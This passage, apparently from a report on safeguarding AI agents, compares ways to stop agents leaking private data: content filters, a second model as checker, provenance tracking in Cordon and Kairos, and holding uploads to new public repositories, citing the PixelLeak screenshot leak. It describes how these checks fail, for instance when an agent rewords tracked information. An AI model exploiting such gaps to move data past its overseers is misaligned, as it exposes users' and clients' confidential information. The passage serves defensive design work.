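A check can let private content out because it fails to identify it as private. Text filters can miss screenshots and ordinary-looking passwords. A second language model may catch more, but it may lack the context to identify a client's name as confidential or a feature as unreleased.

Cordon and Kairos partly avoid this problem by tracking where information came from. If the operator has marked the customer database as sensitive, Cordon can hold back a summary of it without recognising any names. Somebody still has to mark the data, though, and the developer in the billing example may not have known that the test file contained real customers' data.

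Tracking can also be too cautious. Hempel and colleagues considered treating everything an agent produces as affected by everything it has read. Kairos would then defer nearly every action after the agent first read something untrusted, and the reviewer would get enough requests to cause approval fatigue. Kairos matches specific values instead, so it holds fewer harmless actions but can lose track of information when the agent rewords it.

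Checking the destination avoids some of these difficulties. Software can usually find out whether a repository is public, even when it can't easily tell whether a picture of a billing screen is confidential. A rule that holds every upload to a new public repository would have caught the PixelLeak screenshots without examining the images. It would also delay developers who meant to publish something, but most of them create public repositories so rarely that one extra question would be a minor inconvenience.
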